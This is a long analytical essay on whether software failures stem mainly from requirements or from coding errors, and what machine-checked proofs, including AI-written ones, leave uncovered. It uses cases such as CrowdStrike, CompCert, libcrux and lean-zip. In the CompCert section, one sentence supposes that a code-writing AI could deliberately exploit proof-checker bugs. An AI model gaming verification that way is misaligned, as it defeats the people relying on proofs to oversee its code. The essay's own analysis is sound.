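News reports cover ordinary software broadly but in little depth. For *Thirty Years of Software Problems in the News*, Ko, Dosono and Duriseti (2014) collected 386,381 articles from 1980 to 2012 containing the word "glitch". They grouped the articles into 58,577 stories and read a sample of 6,705, of which 3,977 were about software. Most of these reported frustration or at worst a delay of a few hours, usually from a service outage in government, transport, finance or information services. About once a month, a story reported a death, an injury or a threat to somebody's food or shelter.

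Journalists rarely know the technical cause, so these stories can't show what share of the failures began in the requirements. Ko and colleagues remark that many of the notable failures involved a mismatch between reality and a model of it. For instance, pensioners lost their benefits because a system listed them as dead, and toddlers appeared on a no-fly list. This resembles Leveson's account of controllers with a false model of the process, but a false record can come from bad code or a typing mistake as easily as from a bad specification.

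The cause of one recent outage is much better documented. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how an update to the company's security product Falcon crashed Windows computers around the world on 19 July 2024. Falcon's sensor runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where one bad memory access can stop the whole computer. The sensor regularly receives files from CrowdStrike of patterns that may indicate an attack.

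1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor with a new template for such patterns. A definitions file gave the template 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.
2. The tests and the first few updates used a wildcard in field 21, meaning "match anything", so the sensor never needed the missing value.
3. The update of 19 July contained a specific pattern for field 21. A validation program approved it, on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values.
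4. The sensor tried to read the 21st of 20 values without checking the length of the list, and Windows crashed.

The definitions file seems to have been right, because CrowdStrike later changed the code to supply 21 values. The code therefore didn't match a correct specification, so this was an implementation error. An attempt to prove the sensor memory-safe would have failed at step 4. A proof could have missed the error only if engineers had verified the pattern-matching code by itself and assumed that the rest of the sensor always supplied 21 values.

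The outage grew so large because CrowdStrike did not release the update in stages, a failing it lists among its findings. It now sends such updates to successively larger groups of computers. A proof about the code would not have added that precaution. One could also argue that the software lacked a requirement that one faulty pattern file must never stop a customer's computer. But the code violated an existing rule, and a proof could have prevented the crash without anyone foreseeing how it would happen.

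### Surveys of software projects

People often cite project surveys to show how much damage bad requirements do. The best known are the "CHAOS" reports by the Standish Group, a consultancy. The National Research Council quotes one result in which 28% of projects succeeded, 23% were cancelled and 49% were "challenged", meaning that they overran significantly or delivered limited functionality. In a British Computer Society survey of 1,027 projects, 130 succeeded, including three of the more than 500 development projects.

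The Council warns that the exact figures are in dispute because few such surveys publish their definitions, methods or raw data. The article it cites for the Standish result has two possible failure rates in its title, 70% and 10–15%. These surveys also don't measure serious failure. A project can finish a year late, perhaps because someone's estimate was too optimistic, and still deliver software that works correctly.

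The NaPiRE ("Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering") surveys ask practitioners what problems they have with requirements and what they think causes them. The answers can help a company decide what to improve in its requirements work. But the surveys record opinions about projects and don't trace the causes of particular failures. Because they ask only about requirements, they also can't show whether coding causes more trouble than requirements do.

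### Medical devices

FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) is the original source of the figure, cited earlier, that later changes to the software caused almost 80% of software-related recalls. The figure shows when the defects were introduced but not what kind they were.

Wallace and Kuhn, in *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, looked at what the defects were. They examined 383 software recalls from 1983 to 1997, none of which involved a death or serious injury, and had enough information to classify 342. The largest classes were:

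| Type of fault | Share of the 342 recalls |
|---|---|
| Logic | 43% |
| Calculation | 24% |
| Change impact | 6% |
| Data | 5% |
| Requirements | 4% |

This appears to be the opposite of the pattern in Leveson's accidents, but Wallace and Kuhn had only brief descriptions to work from and classified most doubtful cases by what went wrong at the point of failure. In one of their examples, a device misbehaves when two conditions reach their limits at the same time. The requirements might never have mentioned that combination, or the design or code might have mishandled it. Without more information, they called most such faults "logic". If every logic fault and every omission (another 3%) began in the requirements, their share would rise from 4% to 50%.

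The same approach explains why "change impact" is only 6%, even though the FDA traced 79% of recalls to later changes. Wallace and Kuhn recorded a counting error as a calculation fault even if a change had introduced it.

A later National Academies publication says that software's share of recalls has nearly doubled from an earlier figure of 6%. It attributes this to a failure to apply well-known systems engineering techniques, "especially during specification". This explanation may be right, but the recall data support it only if many of the logic faults were really specification errors.

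### A NASA mission with more coding faults

Safety-critical software does not always fit the usual pattern either. *Software Faults, Failures, and Fixes* (Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill, 2016) covers 2,500 change requests from a safety-critical NASA mission with millions of lines of code. Engineers filed these requests over ten years because the software failed, or might fail, to conform to a requirement. Coding faults caused almost half of the safety-critical failures and 53% of those discovered in orbit.

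Only 3% of the requests came from orbit, so the 53% is about 40 of 75 failures. Treating the 75 as a random sample gives a 95% range of 42% to 64%, still far above the 15% for design and implementation in HSE's count.

The choice of data may explain part of the difference. Requests entered the study because software had departed from its requirements, so engineers might not have filed one when software did something harmful that no requirement forbade. The label "coding fault" may also cover cases where a programmer misread a requirement. Lutz would have traced these to misunderstanding, but a proof could still have caught them.

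However, engineers changed the requirements in 53% of the requests and the code in 47%. They changed only the requirements in 39%, only the code in 33%, and both in 14%. Some of the requirements they changed were wrong, but they may have changed others because it was easier to amend a document than working software.

An earlier study of two large systems, Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova's *Common Trends in Software Fault and Failure Data* (2009), found that a single failure often results from several faults in different parts of the system. Counts that assign only one fault type to each failure leave this out.

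### How checking changes the mix

Leveson's "none" may partly reflect how well developers test code against its requirements. Suppose a team makes 100 requirements errors and 100 implementation errors, and its checks remove 50 of the requirements errors and 95 of the implementation errors. Requirements errors then make up 50 of the 55 that remain, or 91%.

In general, write R and C for the numbers of requirements and coding errors that people make, and r and c for the fractions that checking removes. The share of requirements errors among the survivors is

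R(1 − r) ÷ [R(1 − r) + C(1 − c)]

The example's removal rates are invented, but it shows that an accident count is weak evidence of how many errors programmers and specifiers make. HSE attributed 15 incidents to specification and 5 to design and implementation. With the same removal rates, a team that made 30 requirements errors and 100 coding errors would get the same result. For such a team, proof would improve the checking of code, which already works fairly well. In the example, it would remove only 5 of the 55 errors.

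Checking can also lower the share of requirements errors. On the NASA mission, Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill found that requirements faults made up a smaller share of the failures in orbit than of those found during development and testing, while the share of coding faults rose. Engineers had found about half of the problems by analysis and 38% by testing, and analysis did better than testing on every type of fault except coding faults. For example, if checking removes 90 of 100 requirements errors and 80 of 100 coding errors, 10 of the remaining 30 are requirements errors, so their share falls from half to a third.

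Strict testing also doesn't guarantee that few coding errors survive. The National Research Council cites a study of avionics software certified at the two strictest levels. The highest level requires more thorough testing of the code, but the study found no clear difference between the levels in the anomalies that remained, which included many serious, safety-related defects. These defects make it hard to assume that 95% removal is normal even in aviation, although few of them may ever have caused an accident.

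### How many failures proof could remove

Let i be the fraction of serious failures that implementation errors cause. If every program had a perfect proof, the fraction of failures left would be 1 − i. Cheap code may also lead people to build more systems. Suppose the number of systems grows by a factor g and each one fails from other causes as often as before. The total number of failures is then g(1 − i) times the original number, so the gain disappears when

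g = 1/(1 − i)

| Source of the estimate | i | Failures left | Growth that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's control-system incidents | 15% | 85% | 1.18 times |
| Prokop's incidents, programming errors only | 18% | 82% | 1.22 times |
| NASA mission, failures in orbit | 53% | 47% | 2.1 times |
| Memory-safety share at Microsoft and in Chromium | 70% | 30% | 3.3 times |

The average system becomes safer in every row. But if HSE's figure is typical, an 18% increase in the number of systems is enough to return total failures to their original level.

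The last row counts vulnerabilities, many of which nobody ever exploits, and a company can remove most memory-safety errors without AI-written proofs by using a language like Rust. On Android, these errors are now below 20% of vulnerabilities, so proving memory safety there would leave most vulnerabilities in place. To remove other coding errors, people would have to specify what each program should do, which is much harder than forbidding bad memory access in every program.

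The calculation also assumes that proofs cover all the code. If they cover only the code responsible for a fraction q of implementation failures, 1 − qi of all failures remain. When i is 70% and q is 50%, 65% of failures remain, and growth by a factor of 1.54 cancels the gain.

Another assumption is that each failure has one cause. If a failure needs both a coding error and a requirements error, proof could prevent it by removing the coding error, even if analysts attributed the failure to requirements. If either error alone would have caused the failure, proof would not prevent it, even if analysts blamed the code.

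Harm may grow more slowly than the number of systems, because people will probably use cheap code first where little is at stake, and a new system can save lives by replacing a more dangerous manual procedure. But systems also fail through their interactions, and the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of systems. Ten connected systems form 45 pairs, and 20 form 190.

The weakest assumption is that failures from other causes stay as frequent in each system. They might become rarer if engineers use the time they save to work on the specification. They might become more frequent if less experienced people write specifications, or if no programmer is left to question a strange rule. By the same formula, at HSE's 15%, an 18% increase in the rate of all other failures would cancel the benefit of proof even if nobody built more systems. At 70%, that rate would have to more than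 triple.

A company could use up that margin by testing less once it has proofs. In the worked example, testing and other checks caught 50 of the 100 requirements errors, so 50 requirements errors and 5 coding errors remained. If the company proves all its code correct but tests less and catches only 40 of the requirements errors, no coding errors remain, but 60 requirements errors do, for a total of 5 more errors than before.

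## What has failed in software that was proved correct

Searching for bugs in software that already has a machine-checked proof is the closest thing to a direct test of which errors remain after proof. Researchers who did this found most of the bugs in unproved code, often right next to proved code. They found few errors in what people had asked for, though the remaining failures should be of that kind if proof removes the implementation errors.

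### Three distributed systems

A distributed system runs one service on several computers, or replicas, so that it survives when one crashes. The replicas have to agree on what has happened even if the network delays messages or delivers them twice, and programmers often get the protocols for this wrong. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examines three systems whose developers had proved that the code implements such a protocol. IronFleet, proved in Dafny, and Verdi, proved in Coq, each make a group of replicas behave like a single server. Chapar, also proved in Coq, stores data under a weaker guarantee called causal consistency, where nobody sees an effect without being able to see its cause.

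The researchers found 16 bugs in a search that took more than eight months. They read the code, specifications and documentation for assumptions that might be false, and wrote tests for the ones they doubted. They also ran the systems with a tool that duplicated network packets and made disk operations fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others.

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
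|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allows a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reports success when the prover has crashed |
| Unproved code around the proved part | 11 | Verdi's server expects one read from the network to return a whole request |

The researchers looked specifically for mistakes in the proved protocols and found none. In four unverified systems in real use, developers had confirmed 12 protocol bugs in a single year, with at least one in each system.

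Some of the 16 bugs nevertheless broke a property that the developers had proved. Chapar's servers sent each other updates over UDP, a simple network protocol that can lose packets or deliver them twice. In one test, a client stored "NA" under a key and then replaced it with "Request". A second client read "Request" and stored "Reply" under another key. The network then delivered the "NA" update a second time, and a server reapplied it. A third client could now read "Reply" but found "NA" instead of "Request", so it saw the effect without the cause. Chapar's proof was still sound, but it assumed a network that neither loses nor repeats messages. That assumption, part of D in Zave and Jackson's terms, was false for UDP. The developers replied that causal consistency holds whenever the assumption does.

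Nine of the 11 bugs in the unproved code made servers crash or hang. The developers of Verdi and Chapar had not tried to prove that this couldn't happen. One crash occurred in a function that Coq had generated from proved code. The function ran out of stack memory when a replica fell more than 500,000 requests behind, and the proof did not cover memory use.

IronFleet's specification did not require the code to ignore repeated requests. This gap did no harm, because the code ignored them anyway. But when Fonseca and colleagues disabled that feature by changing seven lines, the proof still succeeded. The developers said they had known about the gap and did not consider it a bug, because the guarantee as they defined it did not cover repeated requests. An AI working only from that specification could have left the feature out.

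The bug in the build tool was more alarming. The tool stopped reading the verifier's output at a line reporting no errors, so it missed a later line reporting that the prover had crashed. Whenever that happened, it would accept any program, even one containing a false assertion. Another of the 16 bugs, a set of incompatible libraries, did make the prover crash. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the part of the verifier that does the reasoning.

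### CompCert and ten other compilers

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. CompCert, a compiler for the C language, comes with a proof that its output behaves as the C program should, provided the language standard defines the program's behavior.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested C compilers with a tool that writes random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. If one compiler's version gave a different result from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and produced wrong code for others without warning.

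CompCert also had bugs, but in different places. Six bugs that made it generate wrong code were in its front end, which reads the C program and had not been proved correct at the time. One program tested whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1, and the compiled code evaluated the comparison as false.

Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. As a result, CompCert generated an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, although the instruction's 16-bit field allows at most 32,768. The assembler, which runs after CompCert, rejected the instruction, as CompCert's developers had expected it to.

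Yang and colleagues used about six years of processor time looking for bugs in CompCert's optimising stages and found none, though the other compilers all had bugs in those stages. Partly because of their reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end, and by early 2011 Yang's group could no longer make the development version produce wrong code.

Later bugs also turned up in parts of CompCert that its proof does not check. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) mentions an instruction that CompCert printed in the wrong order, and two whose formal descriptions omitted the fact that they overwrite certain registers. Users can reduce the risk of such bugs by using only CompCert's proved parts. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a platform for nuclear safety systems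 that uses CompCert but avoids its unproved extensions.

The proof checker is a smaller worry, at least when the authors are honest. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, cite an average of one critical bug a year in Coq. They think it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers would accidentally trigger one in a way that let a wrong optimisation past both inspection and testing. But they assume that nobody is trying to exploit such bugs. That is a safe assumption about CompCert's developers, but people can't make it about an AI that writes code if they want proofs so that they don't have to trust it.

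### A cryptographic library

The first of two recent cases is libcrux, a library by the company Cryspen. It includes two new standards designed to resist quantum computers: ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Cryspen writes the code in Rust and proves parts of it by translating it into F*, a language for proofs.

One failure did reach the running code. Some ARM processors have an instruction that speeds up SHA-3, which both standards rely on, and libcrux included a substitute for processors without it. According to GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025), the substitute was unverified and passed the wrong arguments, so users could get wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures. Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Cryspen writes in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that he introduced a bug of this kind, in code that never ran on the newer machines he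 used for testing. The proofs of the algorithms depended on that code being correct.

Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, lists 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. He places nine in unverified code and four in the specifications and proofs. Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, which audits cryptography and has quarrelled publicly with Cryspen, but anyone can check the clearest of the four by arithmetic.

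To save space, ML-KEM stores numbers from 0 to 3,328 in fewer bits, d of them, and later expands them again. Expanding a stored number y means multiplying it by 3,329, dividing by 2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor before dividing and then round down:

(3,329y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) ÷ 2ᵈ

The formal specification added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. That constant is correct for the reverse operation, which divides by 3,329, and whoever wrote the specification seems to have used it for both. With d = 1 and y = 0, the specification gives 832 instead of 0. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", claims the result is wrong for every input at all five values of d it lists. The claim is right for four of them but exaggerated for d = 11, where the two formulas differ for only 640 of the 2,048 inputs.

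The Rust code used the correct formula, so it did not match its incorrect specification, and an attempt to prove that they matched should have failed. Symbolic Software reports that F* never attempted the proof, because the build settings made it accept that module's proofs without checking them. Bhargavan writes that Cryspen re-verifies all the code before accepting any change, and that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. The two sides partly differ over whether "verified code" includes the specification.

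This error was harmless because a person had written the code independently, using the published standard. If AI had written the code to fit the formal specification, the code would have contained the wrong constant and the proof would have succeeded. Standard test data would probably have exposed the error, which is a reason to keep such tests.

Bhargavan also gives figures for an older library, HACL\*, which Firefox and Linux use. Its developers have verified 245,000 lines of source code. In nine years they twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unproved C that connect the library to particular machines.

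### A compression program written by AI agents

The other case is lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib that de Moura offers as evidence for AI-written proofs. Its main theorem is that decompressing compressed data returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes using a Claude agent to fuzz lean-zip, which means running it on vast numbers of random or malformed inputs. The theorems and documentation were removed first so that Claude wouldn't see that the code was verified and give up.

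In almost 106 million runs, Claude found no memory errors in the compiled Lean code. It found two bugs elsewhere, and a 156-byte ZIP file could trigger either one.

1. A ZIP file states how large each item in it is. The part of lean-zip that reads these files passed the stated size straight to Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every Lean program, as the number of bytes to read.
2. The runtime added 24 bytes for its own records and reserved that much memory.
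3. If the file gave the size as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the addition wrapped around to 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes and could then write far more than that into them.
4. If the file gave a somewhat smaller but still absurd size, the computer ran out of memory and the program crashed.

The overflow in step 3 affected every version of Lean up to then. A release of 14 April fixed it, and such a request now produces an error (Lean, 2026). The crash in step 4 came from a bug in lean-zip itself, which didn't compare the stated size with the size of the file, as the ordinary unzip program does. Requiring that check would have stopped both files, but nobody had stated or proved anything about that part of the program. The main theorem didn't help because it concerns only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, and an attacker can send any data.

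The absence of memory errors is weaker evidence for the value of proof than it seems. Lean prevents many such errors by itself, and Claude, which didn't know about the theorems, credited the language. The fuzzing also checked mainly for crashes and memory errors, so it was a weak test of whether the decompressed data were right.

### Three causes of failure after proof

People often describe all these cases as "specification problems" or "limits of verification", but they have three different causes:

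- **A wrong specification.** It contradicts what people want, as with the constant 1,664.
- **An incomplete specification.** Everything in it is right, but people wanted something more, as with IronFleet's repeated requests.
- **A false assumption about tools, hardware or unproved code.** The specification is what people want, but something the proof relies on is untrue, as with Chapar's network.

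To tell a false assumption from a faulty specification, suppose everything the proof relied on had been true. If people would then have got what they wanted, the cause was a false assumption. Otherwise the specification was at fault, and the fix is to correct a statement in it or add one.

This test gives the following count for the bugs described above. For CompCert, the count includes only the eight bugs in the front end and the processor description. Kobeissi's nine bugs in unverified code count as false assumptions, although some may also involve a missing requirement.

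| Software | Wrong specification | Incomplete specification | False assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three distributed systems (Fonseca and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| CompCert (Yang and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| libcrux and related library (Kobeissi) | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| lean-zip (kirancodes.me) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **3** | **2** | **34** |

False assumptions account for 34 of the 39, or 87%. In those cases people knew what they wanted and had stated it correctly, so the errors were not errors of intent. The other five could be, but three of them are wrong specifications that look like clerical mistakes. The writer of one had put the correct rule in an English comment beside the code, and the writer of another had typed the wrong variable name. The remaining two are omissions, and IronFleet's developers say theirs was deliberate.

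Leveson's broad definition of flawed requirements includes wrong assumptions about the equipment, so it could cover some of the 34, but many of them were programming mistakes. Fonseca and colleagues trace every bug in the unproved code around the three systems they studied to a mismatch between that code and the assumptions the proved part relied on. Read literally, those assumptions are a specification that the code violated. Proof had kept implementation errors out of the parts it covered, but they survived in the unproved code.

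The 34 need different remedies. The survey *QED at Large* (2020) divides what a proof depends on but does not establish into formal models of parts of the system, parts with no model, and the tools that check the proof. CompCert's model of the PowerPC was wrong, and so was a statement about multiplication on Intel processors that undermined some of the ML-DSA proofs, according to Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026). Engineers can test such models against the real processor. Lean's runtime had no model, so engineers have to test it or prove it correct. Developers can test the tools by giving them an incorrect program and checking that they reject it. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests like this that detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found.

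### How far the results apply to ordinary software

These programs are few, and experts built them at great expense. Donaldson (2026) reports in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that 32,000 of CompCert's 42,000 lines of Coq are proof. Another 4,000 define the languages involved and 6,000 are the compiler itself, so even here the specification is two-thirds as long as the compiler. But CompCert's developers could work from a published standard for C, and the other teams had published protocols or standards that give exact formulas. Other people had already settled most of what the software should do. The developers of a hospital's booking system have no such document, and would probably make more mistakes in deciding what it should do.

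The search methods are also better at finding coding errors than errors of intent. Fuzzing finds crashes, and comparing compilers finds disagreements between them. If the C standard required something foolish, every compiler would implement it, and comparing them would not reveal the problem. Finding an error of intent requires knowing what the users need, and none of these studies involved asking them.

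Other features of the sample also inflate the share of bugs found in unproved code. The three distributed systems were research prototypes with handwritten connecting code, and nobody had used them heavily enough to find and fix the bugs. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, developers can also prove more of the surrounding code, as CompCert's developer did by hand. If proofs had covered all the connecting code in the three systems and the tools had worked correctly, specification errors would have accounted for 2 of 2 bugs instead of 2 of 16, even though the specifications were no worse.

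## Whether specifiers can find their own errors before use

People who specify something new, with no published standard to work from, have to find their own mistakes, preferably before anyone depends on the software. The two established ways to do this are to write the requirements in a formal notation and check them with a tool before any code exists, or to use hazard analysis to search for ways the whole system could cause harm. Spacecraft anomaly reports give some idea of what careful specifiers still fail to foresee.

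### What a formal notation exposes

Lutz recommended formal specifications alongside natural language in 1993. One well-documented notation is older than that. Engineers first used the Software Cost Reduction method (SCR) on the flight software of the US Navy's A-7 aircraft. It describes behaviour in tables, which list conditions and the output that each one calls for. Two rules apply to every table, whatever its subject. Write c₁ to cₙ for the conditions in a row, ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and":

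- **Coverage:** c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ … ∨ cₙ is always true, so no case is missing.
- **Disjointness:** cᵢ ∧ cⱼ is never true for two different conditions, so no situation calls for two outputs.

Suppose an emergency system must inject coolant into a reactor when the water pressure drops below 900. If a specifier writes a table with the rules "inject below 900" and "do not inject above 900", it omits a pressure of exactly 900 and fails the coverage check. If the specifier changes the conditions to "900 or below" and "900 or above", both rules apply at 900 and the table fails the disjointness check. A table with the conditions "below 900" and "900 or above" passes both checks.

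In *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (1996), Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw described running such checks on a revised version of the A-7 document. In 36 condition tables, their tool found 17 genuine errors, all of them missing cases. In nine, the tables covered only two of a variable's three possible values. Another three dated from a revision that added a fourth steering phase without updating every table. The tool also found 57 overlaps among the rules for switching between modes, though a few of these probably involve events that can't happen. In one overlap, the navigation system could go into either of two modes when the Doppler radar became available at a latitude between 70 and 80 degrees and certain other conditions held.

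The whole analysis took about four minutes of computing. Two teams, one of which included Labaw, had already reviewed the document carefully. Heitmeyer and colleagues suggest that people miss this kind of error because a missing case, unlike an overlap, isn't visible in the table itself. To notice one, a reviewer must know every value a variable can take, and that information was elsewhere in the document or absent. They also quote David Parnas on the certification of a Canadian nuclear plant's shutdown system, where reviewers did these checks by hand. Parnas thought the simple checks took so much time that they distracted the reviewers from harder questions about safety.

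But these checks can't show whether the table suits the system's purpose. If the safe limit in the reactor example were really 950, the table with 900 would still pass. It would pass even if the specifier had swapped the two outputs, so that coolant flowed only while the pressure was high.

To find errors like that, people have to state separately what the system must achieve and check the tables against that statement. The A-7's specifiers had written down five properties the system must have. Researchers translated the tables for a model checker, a program that searches every state a system can reach, and found that they violated an important one. The tables allowed the aircraft to fire a weapon at a target's coordinates when the aircraft's own recorded position was unreliable.

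A second case comes from the avionics company Rockwell Collins. *Tools for constructing requirements specifications* (Heitmeyer, Archer and colleagues, 2005) reports that the SCR tools exposed 28 errors in the company's specification of a flight guidance system, though the project leader had called the specification "our best effort" at getting it right by hand. In an earlier tally of 24 errors, the engineers had found a third while writing the specification in the SCR notation, a third by running the consistency checker and a third by running the specification in a simulator. If AI wrote the specification and the engineers only approved it, they might miss the errors they would have found by writing it.

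The same company later tried to check every requirement of a similar system, a flight guidance system that compares an aircraft's position, speed and attitude with the desired values and works out the pitch and roll needed to correct the difference. Miller, Tribble and colleagues, in *Proving the Shalls*, started with several hundred English requirements for the logic that decides which mode the system is in. They built a formal model of that logic, about 160 pages long, and translated 281 requirements into formulas. A model checker took less than an hour to test whether the model satisfied them. The work revealed numerous errors in both the English requirements and the model, including several that simulation had missed.

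One class of errors occurred when several inputs changed at once. Twenty-one inputs could do this, which gives about two million combinations, and some of them put the model into an unsafe state. The team fixed this by ranking the inputs by priority. Miller and colleagues say that without formal verification they could never have convinced themselves that the result was safe.

Another error was in the requirement that pressing the heading switch should select heading mode. The checker found that the model did not respond to the switch if a more urgent event arrived at the same time, or if that half of the duplicated system was on standby. The team decided that the model was right and added both exceptions to the requirement.

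Somebody had to make that decision, because a failed check shows only that the model and the requirement disagree. The team also discovered that the switch for the pilot's guidance cues did nothing if the aircraft was flying too fast while the cues were showing. They recorded this as an exception and proved that the switch worked otherwise, unless a more urgent event occurred. The proof doesn't show whether a pilot would expect the switch to do nothing then. To find out, someone would have to ask pilots or watch them use the switch.

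A similar analysis of a prototype controller for an unmanned aircraft found 10 errors in the model and only 2 in the requirements. This is roughly what we would expect if each requirement is the standard for judging the model. The analysis can reveal a wrong requirement only if it conflicts with the model or another requirement, and it won't conflict if the same people made the same mistake in both.

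### How reliably people write and read formulas

The checks depend on the formulas being right, and people wrote all 281 by hand in temporal logic, which describes how a system changes over time. Miller and colleagues needed only two patterns for nearly all of them: a condition that holds in every reachable state, and a condition on what may happen in the next step. Most translations took a few minutes.

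Even these simple patterns leave room for mistakes, and checking tends to expose formulas that demand too much but miss those that demand too little. The operator AG means "in every state the system can reach". Without it, a formula describes only the starting state. One requirement was that the mode display must be off when the power comes on, so its formula correctly has no AG. If someone added AG, the formula would mean that the display never comes on, and the checker would reject it. But if someone left AG out of a rule that should always hold, the checker would test the rule only at power-up and could approve a model that broke it a second later.

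The English can also have more than one reasonable translation. Another requirement was that, if the guidance cues are off, the system shall display them when the autopilot is engaged. The team's formula applies at the moment somebody engages the autopilot. Another reader might think the cues must stay on for as long as the autopilot is engaged. Only the team's formula would let a pilot turn the cues off during automatic flight. A checker can't choose between the two readings, but it could produce this example for a person to consider.

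Two audits of finished documents give some idea of how often trained people get formal statements wrong. In the A-7 document, 11 of the 36 condition tables (31%) still had at least one missing case after both expert reviews. The audit of the CLEVER benchmark found a higher rate, about half. These rates don't show how often a trained engineer would misread a given formula, which would take an experiment with known right answers to measure. They do suggest that one careful reading by an expert is not enough to establish that a formal specification is right.

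Proving the properties required less knowledge of aircraft than stating them. When Miller and colleagues switched from the model checker to a theorem prover, a graduate student with no avionics experience completed most of the proofs. People who knew the prover but not the flight guidance system could usually finish a proof as quickly as people who knew both. This fits the proposal to have AI do the proofs, but someone who knows the aircraft still has to decide what to prove. Miller and colleagues took their safety properties from a hazard analysis.

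### Hazard analysis with STPA

Fault tree analysis is a traditional way to study hazards. An analyst starts with an accident and works backwards to combinations of failures that could cause it, such as a valve sticking while an alarm is broken. The method suits equipment that wears out or breaks. It can also include software, but an analyst who looks only for failures may overlook a program that could contribute to the accident while doing what its specification says.

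Leveson's alternative, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), starts from the control loop. Her example of a chemical reactor with a catalyst valve and a water valve is simple enough to show how the method works.

1. **Name the losses and hazards.** The loss is an explosion or a release of chemicals. The hazard is catalyst in the reactor while no cooling water is flowing.
2. **Draw the control structure.** An operator gives instructions to a computer, the computer commands the two valves, and sensors report back to both.
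3. **Find the unsafe commands.** For each command, the analyst asks whether it could be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. **Ask how each unsafe command could come about.** The cause may be a broken part, but it may also be a wrong rule, a delay, or a false picture of the process in the computer or in the operator's mind.

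The third step gives a table like this one:

| Command | Omitted | Given when it shouldn't be | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the water valve | Catalyst enters without cooling | Not dangerous here | It opens after the catalyst valve | It closes while catalyst remains |
| Open the catalyst valve | Not dangerous here | No water is flowing | It opens before water reaches the condenser | It stays open after the water has stopped |

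In the fourth step, the analyst might ask why the computer would open the catalyst valve with no water flowing. Perhaps the computer treats the water as flowing because it has commanded the water valve to open, but a technician has shut off the supply. No component has failed, and the program follows its rule. The analysis therefore adds a requirement that the computer keep the catalyst valve closed unless a flow sensor shows water in the condenser, and close it if the flow stops. It also identifies the assumption that the sensor measures the flow itself, not the position of the water valve, as something to check.

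A program can be proved to meet that requirement. Hazard analysis could therefore support the specify-and-prove approach by supplying the statements that a consistency check can't. But people have to fill in the table, and someone who doesn't know that technicians shut off the supply may never think of that cause. The four headings guarantee only that somebody has considered each kind of unsafe command.

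Researchers on a US aviation project applied STPA to a flight guidance system and concluded that STPA can catch more errors in the requirements than traditional methods such as fault trees. This is plausible because STPA involves directly examining commands and the information they are based on. But the researchers were judging a method they had applied themselves, and a longer list of findings isn't necessarily better. A stronger test would be to give the same design to separate teams who hadn't heard about an accident it later caused, and see which team found the cause.

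Reviewers can also dismiss a danger after it is found, as they did with the premature touchdown signal on the Mars Polar Lander.

### What the specifiers of eight spacecraft projects missed

Lutz and Mikulski read anomaly reports from eight projects at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where staff write a report whenever a system behaves in a way they did not expect. One set of 463 reports came from integration and system testing of the two Mars rovers that landed in 2004. The other contained nearly 200 critical reports from seven spacecraft already in flight, including Galileo, Cassini and the Mars Polar Lander. According to an earlier version of their study, *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, each of them classified every report separately, and they then settled any differences together.

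In testing, 218 reports led to changes in the flight software. In 46 of these (21%), the change implemented a requirement that had been missing or incomplete. Many of these requirements concerned timing or start-up, where one component depended on another in a way nobody had noticed. One component, for example, had to wait for a motor to complete its first movement.

These discoveries continued at a fairly steady rate, with no sign in these counts that the team was running out of missing requirements. In the earlier version, which covered tests up to mid-December 2002, the count was 35 of 160 (22%). The later reports added about 11 new requirements among 58 software changes (19%), though the researchers may have reclassified some older ones.

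In flight, 44 of the critical reports led to a change in the flight software, and 11 of those changes, or 25%, introduced new requirements. With only 44 cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 39%, so it may be no different from the share in testing. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, give the full breakdown:

| Response to the anomaly | Reports |
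|---|---|
| Change to the code only | 15 |
| New requirement | 11 |
| Change to the design logic | 9 |
| Correction of an earlier patch | 2 |
| Use of a command prepared for emergencies | 1 |
| Fix identified but not made | 1 |
| Not classified | 5 |

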